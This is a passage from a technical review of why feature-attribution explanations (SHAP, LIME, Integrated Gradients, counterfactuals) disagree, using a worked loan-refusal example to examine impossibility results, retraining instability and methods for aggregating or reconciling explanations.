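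Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither treatment of correlations is right in general. Breaking correlations is "true to the model", and keeping them is "true to the data". In their comparisons, breaking correlations did better in credit scoring, where a refused applicant wants to know what the model used. Keeping them did better in biological research, where a biologist may care more about which measurements carry information about a disease, including those that a particular model ignores.

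Each treatment has a drawback. Breaking correlations can create cases unlike any in the training data, so the model has to extrapolate, as *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) illustrates. For example, utilisation is the balance divided by the credit limit, so replacing only one of the three produces an impossible record. Sudjianto and Burakov avoid this by treating the three features as a single block. Keeping correlations requires an estimate of how all the features depend on one another, which is seldom easy to get.

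Users may not realise they have made this choice. Merrick and Taly point out that Lundberg and Lee's definition of SHAP keeps correlations while KernelSHAP breaks them, so the hiring example has two different "SHAP" explanations. For tabular data, Sarpong and Commey recommend breaking correlations by default and discussing the alternative when features are inherently linked.

### Four checks before calling it a disagreement

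Sarpong and Commey also propose a short procedure for anyone who finds that two methods conflict.

1. *Check that both methods explain the same output and divide the input into the same features.* This matters more than it may seem. With an ideal customer as the reference, the Shapley values for the loan *score* favour delinquency and inquiries. For the *decision* (1 for refusal, 0 for approval), they are 5/12 each for history and utilisation and only 1/12 each for delinquency and inquiries, because no applicant is refused without both a short history and high utilisation. Merging history and utilisation into one feature would also change the order, since the merged feature would get 4 points and overtake delinquency.
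2. *Compare the references and the treatment of missing features.* A difference in either can account for the conflict, as it did in the loan and hiring examples.
3. *Measure each method's approximation error against a much larger run.* With 100 randomly chosen references, Merrick and Taly's estimate for the time of day was −10, with a 95% confidence interval from −36 to 15. With the full test set, the interval was 0.0 to 5.1. The first estimate had the wrong sign.
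4. *Report a substantive disagreement only if the first three checks do not explain it.*

The procedure would prevent many false alarms, but as written it misclassifies the two loan notices. The one-at-a-time method and exact Shapley values explain the same score, use the same four features and the same reference, replace missing factors in the same way and involve no sampling. They therefore pass the first three checks, and their conflict would be classed as substantive at the fourth, although neither is wrong. They differ because the one-at-a-time method removes a factor only from the complete application, while Shapley values average the effect of removing it over all combinations of the other factors.

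Sarpong and Commey's more general principle would detect this difference, because it also requires the methods to perturb the input in the same way. But they wrongly claim that disagreement under different choices "reflects the choices, not the model". If the loan formula had no interaction, every method that gives the factors numbers would have produced the same four numbers for this applicant and this reference. The conflict between the notices is therefore evidence of an interaction in the model, the 4 points that history and utilisation add only in combination.

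### When the question is clear and the answer still isn't

Separating the questions removes the contradiction for someone who knows which question each explanation answers. The refused applicant gets a notice that lists "delinquency" and "inquiries" but doesn't indicate that these are reasons the applicant fell short of an ideal customer. The reasons are accurate, but an applicant who reads them as advice on how to get approved is mistaken about which question they answer. Koenen and Wright also warn that anyone who can adjust the reference can favour chosen features.

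Stating the contrast in the notice would help, but someone would still have to decide which contrast applicants are entitled to. Shanklin and colleagues argue that an explanation's purpose and the rules that govern it can justify some of these choices but leave others open, such as whether credit should be split between two factors that have a joint effect.

This view can also be used to defend any method by inventing a question for it, since any algorithm's output is a correct answer to the question of what that algorithm outputs. The view has content only if someone can state the question without mentioning the method and has a reason to ask it. Changing one factor at a time easily meets this standard. Integrated Gradients meets it less well when the factors are yes-or-no, because its result depends on the scores of applicants who cannot exist.

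Some explanations conflict even though they answer the same question. Neely and colleagues tested two approximations of Shapley values and found that they agreed only weakly, and LIME can give different explanations of the same prediction when only the random seed changes. When two programs estimate the same number and get different results, at least one of them is inaccurate, and a pluralist should acknowledge this.

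Finally, a true and exact answer may tell the user very little. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) considers a user who knows the prediction, receives an explanation, and tries to work out which functions the model could still be. If the user can assume nothing else about the model, common explanations rule out nothing of interest. A gradient is the slope at a single point, and a sufficiently irregular model could behave quite differently a tiny distance away. Explanations become informative once the user can assume that the model is simple or that its output changes only gradually. The paper conjectures that a model can have useful local explanations for every case only if it is "already simple".

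## The view that no explanation can have every property wanted of it

Even a clear question about a model may have no answer with every property people want. Several researchers have tried to prove that some of these properties are incompatible, however good the methods become. Most of their arguments concern explanations of one fixed model and help show why methods conflict. The argument about closely correlated features instead concerns conflicts between models that predict equally well.

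### Complete accuracy or an explanation people can grasp

The most general argument is about advanced AI systems. A fully accurate explanation of a decision has to include everything the decision depended on. If a decision depended on more than a person can keep in mind, any explanation that people can understand leaves something out. For such decisions, people would have to choose between a fully accurate explanation and one they can understand.

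Exact descriptions can grow quickly as factors are added. The loan model's four yes-or-no factors have 16 combinations, so a table with 16 entries describes all the bank's decisions. Twenty factors have 1,048,576 combinations, and the full table would take up about 131,000 characters. A model could approve or refuse each combination, so there are 2^1,048,576 possible models, too many for each to have its own short description. Fewer than one in 500 have an exact description at least ten bits shorter than the full table.

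However, the models people train are not picked at random from this list, and the loan formula fits on one line. So no one can tell by counting how much an exact description of a particular AI system could be shortened.

People also seldom need a complete explanation. Suppose the refused applicant's record of high utilisation is a clerical error. The statement "With the correct figure, the bank would have approved the loan" omits nearly everything about the model, but it is true and tells the applicant what they need to know. Partial understanding may therefore be enough for a given purpose. This reply works less well for a developer looking for unknown faults, because nobody can say beforehand which details are safe to omit. For example, a summary of the pneumonia model that kept only the strongest influences might have left out asthma.

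### One attribution, two opposite models

Explanations can also fail on narrow questions, such as whether an applicant who uses 60% of their available credit would lower their risk score by using a little less. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that SHAP and Integrated Gradients can do no better than random guessing at answering such questions.

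The theorem covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is *complete* if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's score for the input and its score for the reference (or its average score, if the method uses many references). Integrated Gradients is one example. A method is *linear* if, whenever one model's score is the sum of two other models' scores, its attributions are the sums of theirs.

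A small example shows the main step. Here are two models that use only utilisation, with straight lines between the points:

| Utilisation | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score in model A | 2 | 4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| Score in model B | 2 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

If the reference is someone who uses no credit, a complete method must give utilisation an attribution of 5 − 2 = 3 in both models. Using 50% instead of 60% would lower the score in model A but raise it in model B. An applicant who sees only the 3 cannot tell which model the bank has, so they must answer in the same way, or with the same probabilities, in both cases:

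P(answers "lower" in A) + P(answers "higher" in B) = 1

A coin flip does equally well. If the method compares the applicant with an average, one can also bend model B's curve far from 60% until the two averages match. With several features, the score can be a sum of such curves, one per feature, and the same construction works for every feature because of linearity.

The theorem holds only for moderately rich classes of models, a condition that neural networks easily meet. It would not apply if the applicant knew that the score was a straight line, because an attribution of 3 over a distance of 0.6 would then mean a slope of exactly 5. The theorem is also a worst-case result, so it shows that models like B are possible but not that they are common.

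Later papers have sometimes misreported this result. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) write that Bilodeau and colleagues proved that "completeness and linearity cannot coexist". But SHAP and Integrated Gradients, the two examples Bilodeau and colleagues give, have both properties. The theorem limits how much a method with both properties can reveal about the model.

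The gradient would be enough to answer this applicant's question, at least for small changes, since it is 5 in model A and −10 in model B. Running the model at 50% would also work. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this second approach, defining the question concretely and then querying the model repeatedly, but it requires access to the model, which a refused applicant normally doesn't have.

A single number that changes gradually from one applicant to the next cannot give every applicant useful advice. Suppose a bank approves loans with a term of at most 2 years or at least 8, and applicants can change their term by up to 3 years. Someone who asks for 4 years must shorten the term, and someone who asks for 6 must lengthen it. If the number's sign shows which way to change the term, it must be negative below 5 years and positive above. Because it changes gradually, it must be 0 at 5 years,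 which would suggest that the term makes no difference, although that applicant could succeed by changing it either way. Two statements, "shorten it to 2" and "lengthen it to 8", would avoid the problem.

### What an explanation lets the user rule out

People often draw conclusions about other cases from an explanation of one applicant's score. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues examine when such conclusions are safe.

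Their definition starts from F, the set of functions that the user considers possible beforehand. Learning the applicant's score narrows this to F_predict, the functions that give that score. Learning the explanation narrows it further to F_explain, the functions that would also have produced that explanation. The explanation is *informative* if the last step rules out some pattern of predictions for other people. Formally, for a large enough random sample S of other cases,

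P(F_explain on S ⊊ F_predict on S) > 0

Here "F on S" means all the combinations of predictions that functions in F can make for the cases in S, and ⊊ means the first set is part of the second but not all of it. This condition is easy to meet, since excluding one pattern with a tiny probability is enough.

Suppose the user knows that the score is a straight line in utilisation and that it is 5 at 60%. Many lines pass through that point, but only one has a slope of 5, so the gradient settles everybody's score. Now suppose the user knows only that the score stays within 0.001 of some straight line. The following model satisfies this:

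s = 2 + 5u + 0.001 × sin(15,000 × (0.6 − u))

Its slope at 60% is 5 − 15 = −10. So a ripple too small to matter for any decision can give the gradient any value, and we then can't learn anything about the underlying line from the gradient.

Günther and colleagues prove similar results for other methods, assuming continuous features and exact calculation.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the user knows only that the model is | Informative if the user also knows |
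|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Differentiable, even with a limit on its slope | A limit on how fast the slope can change |
| SHAP, breaking correlations | A decision tree of any depth | A limit on the depth |
| Anchor that holds for most cases | A decision tree of any depth | A limit on the depth |
| Counterfactual, not necessarily the nearest | A tree of any depth, or a continuous function | A limit on the depth, or on how fast the score changes together with the counterfactual's own score |

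The result is less obvious for SHAP than for gradients, because SHAP uses the model's output for many inputs besides the applicant's. But except for inputs that contribute only to the overall average, these all share at least one exact value with the applicant. If the features are continuous, other people almost never match the applicant exactly on any of them. A tree of unlimited depth can therefore give the other people in any finite sample any scores and still produce the same SHAP values for this applicant. The theorem does not cover the loan formula, because applicants often match on its four yes-or-no factors.

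SHAP is informative for models that are constant within each cell of a fixed grid, as long as there are people throughout the grid. It can stop being informative if two features are perfectly correlated. A developer could then change the SHAP values without changing the prediction for any real person, by changing the model's output for combinations of feature values that nobody has.

Two kinds of explanation remain informative even for very complex models. An anchor that holds without exception guarantees the decision for everyone it covers. The nearest counterfactual guarantees that everyone closer to the applicant gets the same decision as the applicant. But practical search programs use shortcuts and may not find the nearest counterfactual, so their result establishes the decision for only one other case.

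If one explanation from the table is uninformative, so is any finite number of them, provided the anchors do not overlap. The standard here is certainty, and however many explanations agree, a strange enough function could still fit them all. The result does not rule out learning something about a whole model from the common practice of averaging SHAP values over many people. Somebody who considers such functions unlikely may still learn a good deal from the explanations, but Günther and colleagues leave this probabilistic kind of learning to future work.

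Guarantees matter most when a decision could do serious harm, and a provider can restore them by adding facts about the model. Suppose a bank refuses anyone who scores above 6, a counterfactual applicant scores 5, and the score never changes by more than 10 points per unit of distance. Then the bank will approve everyone within 0.1 units of that counterfactual. Günther and colleagues accept that explanations without such guarantees can be useful for exploring data or debugging code, where an occasional unjustified conclusion may do little damage.

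### Two good models, two rankings

Even if a model is known to be simple and its explanations are exact, the bank can get conflicting explanations by retraining it. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of the same events.

Correlated features make the effect easy to produce. Suppose the best formula gives two features a weight of 1 each, and both features have a variance of 1. Moving an amount δ of weight from one to the other increases the average squared error by

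extra error = 2δ²(1 − ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between the features. If ρ is 0.9, the weights (1.3, 0.7) and (0.7, 1.3) both add only 0.018 to the error, compared with 0.18 if the features were uncorrelated. The two formulas are equally accurate, but one ranks the first feature higher and the other ranks the second feature higher.

Caraker and colleagues turned this into an impossibility theorem. They consider rankings of features by their overall importance in a model, such as the average size of their SHAP values, and define three properties:

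- *Faithful*: if a model gives one feature a larger attribution than another, the ranking puts that feature higher.
- *Stable*: the ranking is the same for all the models that training might produce.
- *Complete*: the ranking puts one feature above the other in every pair, without ties. (This is not the completeness of SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which concerns the sum of the attributions.)

No ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete if two models order some pair of features oppositely. Suppose model A relies more on income and model B relies more on the debt-to-income ratio. A complete ranking must put one of these features above the other, and a stable ranking must keep that order for both models, so the ranking will be unfaithful to one of the models.

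The proof is short because most of the result follows directly from the assumption. The result applies to any method that gives each feature a number, and the same reasoning covers a single applicant if the two models rank that applicant's features in opposite orders. The three authors also verified the proof in Lean, a program for checking proofs. In the process, they found and corrected two contradictions in the extra assumptions behind their more detailed results.

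They argue that if two correlated features are interchangeable in the data, ordinary training inevitably produces models that rank them in opposite orders. Swapping the features' roles in a model that favours one gives an equally accurate model that favours the other. If training has no built-in preference, each order should come up half the time, so any fixed order is wrong for about half of the models.

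Features in real data are seldom interchangeable, and correlation alone does not make their ranking unstable. In a dataset of 32,581 loans, age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but Caraker and colleagues found no instability because age contributed about three times as much as the other feature. In data on breast tumours, two measures of cell size had a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance, and two independently trained models ranked them in opposite orders about 48% of the time.

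### How lopsided, and how common

The same paper estimates how strongly a model can favour one of two interchangeable features. *Gradient boosting* builds many decision trees in sequence, each of which corrects errors that the earlier trees left. If the first tree happens to use income, little of what a correlated feature could explain is left for later trees. In an idealised version of this process, the favoured feature's importance exceeds the other's by a factor of

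1 / (1 − ρ²)

The formula gives a ratio of 1/0.36, or about 2.8, at a correlation of 0.8 and 1/0.19, or about 5.3, at 0.9. In tests with XGBoost, a widely used boosting program, the ratio of how often the trees used each feature at a correlation of 0.9 was only 1.3 to 2.5, depending on tree depth. Caraker and colleagues therefore describe the formula as an order-of-magnitude prediction. The impossibility proof doesn't depend on it, because even a slight difference can reverse a ranking.

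They also trained 20 XGBoost models, with different random seeds, on each of 77 public datasets. They called a dataset unstable if more than 10% of the models disagreed with the majority on the order of at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5. By this standard, 52 datasets, or 68%, were unstable.

The paper's introduction presents this as the share of datasets in which the most important feature changes, but the survey counted any dataset with at least one unstable pair of features, even one near the bottom of the ranking. This probably helps explain why the share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for larger ones, which have many more pairs.

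The authors also call 68% a conservative lower bound, because 20 models can easily miss a pair just above the threshold. They put the chance of detecting such a pair at 32% in one place and about 60% in another, but their own calculations give these figures for true rates of 10% and 15% respectively. The survey can also overcount unstable datasets. A pair with a true rate of 5% has a 7.5% chance of appearing unstable, so a dataset with 30 such pairs would have about a 90% chance of counting as unstable if the pairs were independent. Still, the survey establishes that instability is common, at least in benchmark data.

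A simulation of credit refusals comes closer to what applicants would experience. Caraker and colleagues generated 10,000 applications with five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus, and trained 25 models. For 43% of the 6,602 refused applicants, the main reason for refusal depended on which model the bank used. If the notice had combined the five kinds of income into one, most of these applicants would still have learned that the problem was their income.

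The effect also appears with images and signals. *Signal or noise?* compares neural networks that read electrocardiograms, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Networks trained on the same data with different seeds all performed well, but the average correlation between their attribution maps was only 0.52. The paper treats this as a problem for the axiom that functionally equivalent models should have the same attributions. But equally accurate networks can still give different outputs for individual patients, so their maps may differ because the networks are not functionally equivalent.

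Randomness in the explanation method can look like disagreement between models, so an experiment has to separate the two. Caraker and colleagues did this for neural networks trained on the tumour data. They found that 11% of the feature pairs were unstable when they kept one network and reran KernelSHAP with different background samples, compared with 87% when they retrained the network. Most of the instability therefore came from differences between the models.

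### Averaging over retrained models

Since the three properties cannot go together, someone has to give one up. Caraker and colleagues propose giving up completeness. Their method, DASH, trains M models with different seeds, calculates each feature's importance in each model, and takes the average:

average importance of feature j = (1/M) × Σ (importance of j in model i)

If two features are interchangeable, the averages approach the same number as M grows, and the method reports a tie. A test decides whether a remaining difference is large enough to count:

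Z = |average difference| / (standard deviation of the differences / √M)

Suppose that 13 of 25 models give income an importance of 0.5 and the debt ratio 0.1, while the other 12 give the reverse. The averages are 0.308 and 0.292. Z is about 0.2, far below the usual threshold of 1.96, so the report should say that the two features are tied. (The tie means that these models provide no good evidence for either order. The features might still differ slightly.)

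The authors recommend averaging over at least 25 models, which they say reduces reversals to below 1%. That figure comes from one experiment with artificial data, and in another the rate was 3 to 4%. For the two cell measurements in the tumour data, averages over 25 models still reversed about 30% of the time. The number needed depends on the gap Δ between the features' true average importances and on σ, the standard deviation of their difference across models. To keep reversals to 5%, it is about

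M = 2.71 × σ² / Δ²

For the cell measurements, Δ/σ is about 0.15, so the formula requires about 120 models. The paper reports no reversals with 50, but only 50 models were available, so there was probably just one average to compare with itself. Under the formula's assumptions, about 14% of averages of 50 models would still put the two features in the wrong order.

Training so many models takes time and money, but a more basic objection is that the average describes the whole set of models, not the one the bank uses. Suppose the bank's model relies almost entirely on the debt ratio, while half of the retrained models rely on income. A notice that gives the two as joint reasons would be stable, and Caraker and colleagues call such notices honest and compliant. But US lenders must state the factors they actually considered, and this bank's model hardly used income. Reporting a tie between the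 two factors would also mislead a developer looking for a fault in that model.

The theorem does not affect this developer's task. A saved model does not change when the bank trains others, so the developer can rank its features faithfully and completely, and the ranking will stay the same. Caraker and colleagues themselves recommend using the single model's attributions for debugging, accompanied by a warning about instability. Their claim that two auditors may reach opposite conclusions about a proxy for race applies to auditors who train separate models, but not to auditors who examine the bank's own model with the same method and data.

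The average is the better choice for scientists who want to know which measurements predict a disease, because they have no particular interest in the model that one random seed produced. Where both questions matter, a bank could rank the features of its own model and report how many retrained models agree. For example, the debt ratio might be the main factor in the bank's model but in only 12 of 25 others. Caraker and colleagues argue that the only options are an unstable ranking and one with ties, but their proof covers only methods that produce a single definite ranking, and the bank's report would add a frequency to the ranking.

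## The view that disagreement can be reduced or put to use

The two notices about the refused loan conflict because the bank's model contains an interaction, which another model might not have. A bank that is still choosing its model could pick one whose explanations conflict less. Once the model is chosen, someone could combine its explanations, or explain smaller groups of applicants separately so that the methods agree. Researchers have tried all three approaches. Some also argue that conflicts are worth keeping because they show where a model is complicated.

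### Training the model to agree

Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, treat disagreement as something a developer can turn up or down. Ordinary training minimises the prediction error. They added a second goal, that two explanations of the same case should resemble each other. In effect, training then minimises

loss = (1 − λ) × prediction error − λ × [μ × correlation of ranks + (1 − μ) × correlation of sizes]

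where λ sets how much agreement matters compared with accuracy, and μ balances two ways of measuring agreement. (The published formula has a plus sign before the second λ, which would reward disagreement, but the text makes the intention clear.) This kind of training needs explanation methods that are differentiable, so the researchers chose the gradient and Integrated Gradients.

The experiments used small neural networks trained on three public datasets with six or seven features each. On new cases from the housing data, the two methods' pairwise rank agreement rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement also rose between methods not used in the training, from 56% to 79% for SmoothGrad and LIME.

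The cost in accuracy varied. These are the figures for λ = 0.5 and μ = 0.75:

| Dataset | Linear model | Network, ordinary training | Network, trained to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 74.4% | 79.1% | 79.0% |
| California housing | 81.5% | 84.9% | 83.2% |
| Electricity | 73.3% | 81.3% | 80.1% |

People can read a linear model directly, so there is little reason to use a network that is no more accurate. On the housing data, training for agreement removed about half of the network's advantage over the linear model, and with μ = 0 the network's accuracy fell to 80.3%, below the linear model's. Schwarzschild and colleagues' statement that accuracy stays "well above linear models" even at high values of λ therefore fits the other two datasets better.

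Explanations could also agree because they have become meaningless. To check, the researchers added random features and counted how often at least one appeared among an explanation's top five. For LIME on the electricity data, the share fell slightly, from 11.8% to 9.1%. For SHAP on the housing data, it more than doubled, from 8.7% to 20.4%, but random rankings would have included one 98.5% of the time. The explanations had not become meaningless, but the test doesn't show whether they ranked the useful features correctly.

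The networks trained to agree also became more nearly linear. The loan example shows what this can do to decisions. Suppose the bank pushes for agreement so hard that its model loses the interaction altogether. If all 16 kinds of applicant are equally common, the closest formula without an interaction is

s = 2h + 2u + 3d + 2.5q − 1

Every method that assigns numbers to the factors now produces (2, 2, 3, 2.5) for this applicant, so both notices list delinquency and inquiries. The notices are also good advice, since correcting either factor gets the applicant the loan. Under the original formula, correcting only one of them would have led to another refusal. The bank refuses three of the 16 kinds of applicant under each formula, but only one kind under both. It has made its explanations agree by changing who gets a loan, and if the joint effect of history and utilisation is real, the new decisions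 are worse.

Schwarzschild and colleagues can reply that the new model is the one applicants will face, and that a developer can lower λ before the model loses too much accuracy. They claim only that agreement makes the choice of explanation method matter less, not that it makes a model more interpretable. That defence is reasonable for a bank choosing a model, but it doesn't help an auditor, who has to explain the model the bank already uses. The study also involved no users, so it is unknown whether people judge such models better.

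### Averaging the answers

The simplest way to combine explanations of an existing model is to turn each into a ranking and average the ranks. Pirie, Wiratunga and colleagues (2023), in *AGREE*, give more weight to methods that agree with the others. To compare LIME with SHAP for one applicant, for example, their program finds the people whose LIME explanations are most like the applicant's and checks whether their SHAP explanations are also similar. The more similar they are, the more confidence both methods receive. The combined rank of a feature is then

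Σ (confidence in method × feature's rank in that method) / Σ (confidence in method)

(One of the published formulas makes the weights cancel out, leaving a plain average. The results differ from a plain average, so the program presumably followed the description in the text.)

Pirie and colleagues tested the combined explanations by using them to weight features in a nearest-neighbour predictor, which bases each prediction on the five most similar past cases. With separate weights for each case, AGREE matched or beat plain averaging on seven of eight datasets. With one set of weights for the whole dataset, it brought no significant improvement. Their tables also show that, even with separate weights for each case, AGREE did no better on six of the eight datasets than ignoring the explanations and weighting all features equally. The test also favours explanations that highlight features useful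 for prediction, whether or not the explained model relies on them.

Averaging has a more basic problem when the methods measure different things. Short history has a one-at-a-time effect of 4 and a Shapley value of 2, and their mean, 3, measures neither quantity. The averaged values, (3, 3, 3, 2.5), put three factors in a tie and add up to 11.5 instead of 9.5.

The result also depends on which methods the bank includes. Three methods give this applicant identical numbers: changing one factor at a time, the gradient, and gradient times input. If the bank averages these three rankings with the Shapley ranking, history and utilisation rank highest. If it keeps only one of the three and adds Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP, delinquency and inquiries rank highest. Giving more weight to methods that agree with the others only increases the larger group's influence.

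Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, offer an answer to this objection. They choose the weights separately for each prediction, so as to minimise a stated measure of quality. One such measure is

infidelity = average of (change the explanation predicts − actual change in the output)²

over a set of test changes to the input. They prove that a mixture's infidelity is never higher than the weighted average of its parts, and that it is lower by an amount that grows with the differences between them.

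For the loan, suppose the test changes are the four single corrections. Without the rescaling that Decker and colleagues apply to attributions, the one-at-a-time numbers have an infidelity of 0, the Shapley values 2, and an equal mixture 0.5. The mixture's infidelity is lower than the average of the two, as the theorem guarantees, but higher than that of the one-at-a-time numbers alone. The best mixture therefore gives the Shapley values no weight. If the only test change is to correct all four factors at once, the Shapley values score 0 and the one-at-a-time numbers 16, so the best mixture gives the one-at-a-time numbers no weight. An optimised mixture thus answers a definite question, but which question depends on the test changes someone chooses.

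Improving one quality of an explanation can worsen another. On one image network, Decker and colleagues measured how much explanations changed when the picture changed slightly. Combining methods with weights chosen for robustness reduced this to 0.42, compared with 0.52 for the best single method and 0.60 for a plain average, but weights chosen for faithfulness gave 0.64. *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI* (Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo, 2025) weights LIME, SHAP and anchors by several measures at once. Its goal is more modest, mainly to keep the combination from coming last on any measure.

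Weighting the methods differently doesn't help if they share a mistake. LIME and SHAP both test the model on artificial inputs, many of which are unlike any real case. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* cites research showing that a developer can exploit this to make both methods produce harmless-looking explanations for a biased model. Agreement between the two methods is then little evidence of how the model treats real people.

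Agreement between methods can mislead even when nobody intends to deceive. *AGRI-Fidelity* (2026), on detecting poultry disease from sound, points out that steady background noise may score highly with several methods and so look like a robust finding. If the model relies on the noise, the methods are right about the model, but a vet would be wrong to take their agreement as evidence that the noise is related to disease. The paper proposes testing whether the methods agree more than they would by chance, which guards against coincidence but not against methods that share the same flaw.

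### How long a list to compare

Some disagreement depends on how many reasons are compared. If the loan notices list two reasons each, they have none in common. If they list three, one names history, utilisation and delinquency, while the other names delinquency, inquiries and either history or utilisation, so they share two. If they list four, they give the same reasons, though the model and the explanations have not changed.

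Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023), in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, use the attribution scores to determine how many words in a sentence count as important. A word counts if its score is above the sentence's average and higher than the scores of the words on either side. In the sentences they studied, which averaged 21 words, this rule selected an average of 4.5 words for a version of SHAP and 7.3 for Integrated Gradients. People asked to highlight the important words chose about four.

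The rule increased agreement slightly, mainly for Integrated Gradients and gradient times input. For gradient times input, the gain was 0.10 over a one-word list and 0.02 over a four-word list. Neither method gained anything over lists of more than five words. Longer lists generally agree more, so some of the gain may come from comparing more words. The rule also requires features with a natural order, such as words, so it can't be applied to the four loan factors.

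### Regions where the methods coincide

Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations*, object that averaging ranks leaves the cause of disagreement unexamined. To find the cause, they break a model's score into a constant, an effect for each feature alone, and interactions:

score = constant + Σ (effects of single features) + Σ (interactions)

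Methods differ in how much of an interaction they assign to each feature involved. Partial dependence, which records how the average output changes with one feature, assigns none of it. SHAP divides it equally among the features. A local version of permutation importance, which replaces one feature's value and measures the change in output, assigns the full amount to each feature. With an ideal customer as the reference, a short history gets 0, 2 or 4 points, respectively. If a model has no interactions, the three methods must agree.

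A model with strong interactions overall may have almost none among certain kinds of cases. Laberge and colleagues look for such *regions* with a decision tree:

1. Take a sample of cases, 600 in their experiments, and run the model on mixtures in which one case borrows a feature value from another.
2. For each possible way of splitting the cases in two, such as high and low utilisation, calculate how much interaction would remain within the two groups.
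3. Make the split that leaves the least, then repeat the search inside each group.
4. Explain each case by comparing it only with others in its own group.

For the loan, splitting on utilisation leaves two formulas without interactions:

high utilisation: s = 4h + 3d + 2.5q

low utilisation: s = 3d + 2.5q

The refused applicant is in the first group. Compared with a customer who has high utilisation but none of the other factors, the applicant gets 4 points for short history, 3 for delinquency and 2.5 for inquiries under all three methods. In the second group, all three methods give short history 0. The methods no longer disagree about short history in either group, although the model is unchanged.

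However, high utilisation now gets a score of 0 because everyone in the applicant's group has it. A notice with two reasons would name short history and delinquency and leave out utilisation, even though correcting it would get the applicant the loan. If the tree had split on credit history instead, the notice would name high utilisation and delinquency. Because the two splits are equally good, the disagreement is now between trees rather than methods.

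Laberge and colleagues would have the bank report the tree as well as the numbers. The statement "Among applicants with high utilisation, a short history adds 4 points" is true, and the other tree leads to an equivalent statement. People would have more to read and understand than with a single ranking, but the researchers consider this extra effort necessary.

They fitted 540 trees to 60 models of six datasets. Explanations tend to shrink when the comparison group becomes more uniform, which reduces the measured disagreement even if the split is random. They therefore compared their trees with random trees and with ordinary decision trees that group cases by the model's output. Their trees reduced disagreement more than either alternative, although the ordinary trees made the explanations smallest.

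In a model of hourly bicycle rentals, permutation importance ranked "working day" second, SHAP ranked it fourth, and partial dependence gave it no importance. Every tree for that dataset split first on whether the day was a working day. Separate explanations for the two groups showed that the effect of the hour peaks at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days, a difference that averaging the three rankings would have hidden.

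*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to conflicts that arise because some explanation methods break the correlations between features and others keep them. On the bicycle data, after up to three levels of splitting (at most eight regions), 3 to 6% of the original disagreement over interactions remained, as did 2 to 16% of the disagreement over correlations. Since explanations shrink in smaller regions, these percentages probably overstate how much of the conflict the splits resolved.

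The method works best where effects change abruptly, such as between working days and weekends. An interaction between two features with gradual effects, such as hour and temperature, can require many small regions. GRANITE can instead keep pairs of interacting features together and remove only more complicated interactions. On the bicycle data, it split on working days and showed the joint effect of hour and temperature for each group. Users get fewer regions but have to read a two-way chart for each.

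### Conflict as a warning sign

A conflict between explanations can reveal an interaction, as in the loan notices. Laberge and colleagues prove that their three methods, given the same reference data, can conflict about individual cases only if the model has an interaction. For the loan's short history, the highest and lowest of the three results differ by 4 points, exactly the size of the interaction. Laberge and colleagues recommend showing the three rankings side by side when someone prefers not to split the data.

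Comparing methods can also pick out cases for a person to review. The one-at-a-time numbers and the Shapley values conflict for only four of the 16 kinds of applicant, those with both a short history and high utilisation. These include all three kinds that the bank refuses. A reviewer could check whether the joint penalty makes sense for the applicant, and whether both entries are correct. This works only if the methods treat interactions differently. Changing one factor at a time and gradient times input agree about all 16 kinds, so comparing them would flag nobody. A flag isn't evidence of a mistake, since the extra 4 points may be well founded.

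Disagreement between models can be flagged in a similar way. Caraker and colleagues average over retrained models, whereas Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, tries to predict which explanations would stay similar if the model type changed. Across 24 datasets, models of the same type gave similar explanations when their predictions matched, but the explanations of tree-based and linear models agreed much less. The proposed reliability score needs no extra training, so a bank could use it to send doubtful cases to a person. A high score would mean that the explanation is stable, but the decision could still be wrong.

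*XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that displays conflicts between explanations instead of resolving them. The tool works with random forests. Three heat maps, one from LIME and two from versions of SHAP, show how each range of a feature's values affects the prediction. Squares drawn over the heat maps show how many of the forest's decision rules use that range. Users look for agreements and contradictions and judge them using their knowledge of the subject.

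For the German Credit data, all the evidence indicated that savings below 100 marks counted towards a bad rating. For "other instalment plans", the three attribution methods agreed with one another, but the rules indicated the opposite effect, and Kathirgamanathan and colleagues advise caution about that feature. Such a contradiction doesn't necessarily mean the model is behaving oddly, because a forest can use a feature in many rules that each affect few cases. The number of rules therefore doesn't measure a feature's influence.

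Some conflicts between the heat maps are also hard to interpret. For older applicants, LIME and TreeSHAP showed clear effects of age, while KernelSHAP showed almost none. TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP both calculate Shapley values, so the difference may come from sampling error or how they treat missing features rather than from anything unusual about age.

Kathirgamanathan and colleagues argue that agreement between methods makes an explanation less likely to be an artefact of one method, though they state that it doesn't make a model correct or fair. They tried the tool on three experts, two in visualisation and one in meteorological data. All three agreed that it would help them avoid trusting a model too much, and that they could identify the features behind its predictions. One agreed that they understood why the model had made a prediction, and the other two were unsure.

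This is encouraging but weak evidence. The study did not compare the tool with any other. The experts expected to trust models less, but the study did not measure whether they would catch more errors, or test the last step of the process, in which users correct the data or the model after finding a contradiction. The meteorological expert had trouble relating the rules to the heat maps, and the participants also wanted a way to see how features interact.

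## Whether a test can tell which explanation is right

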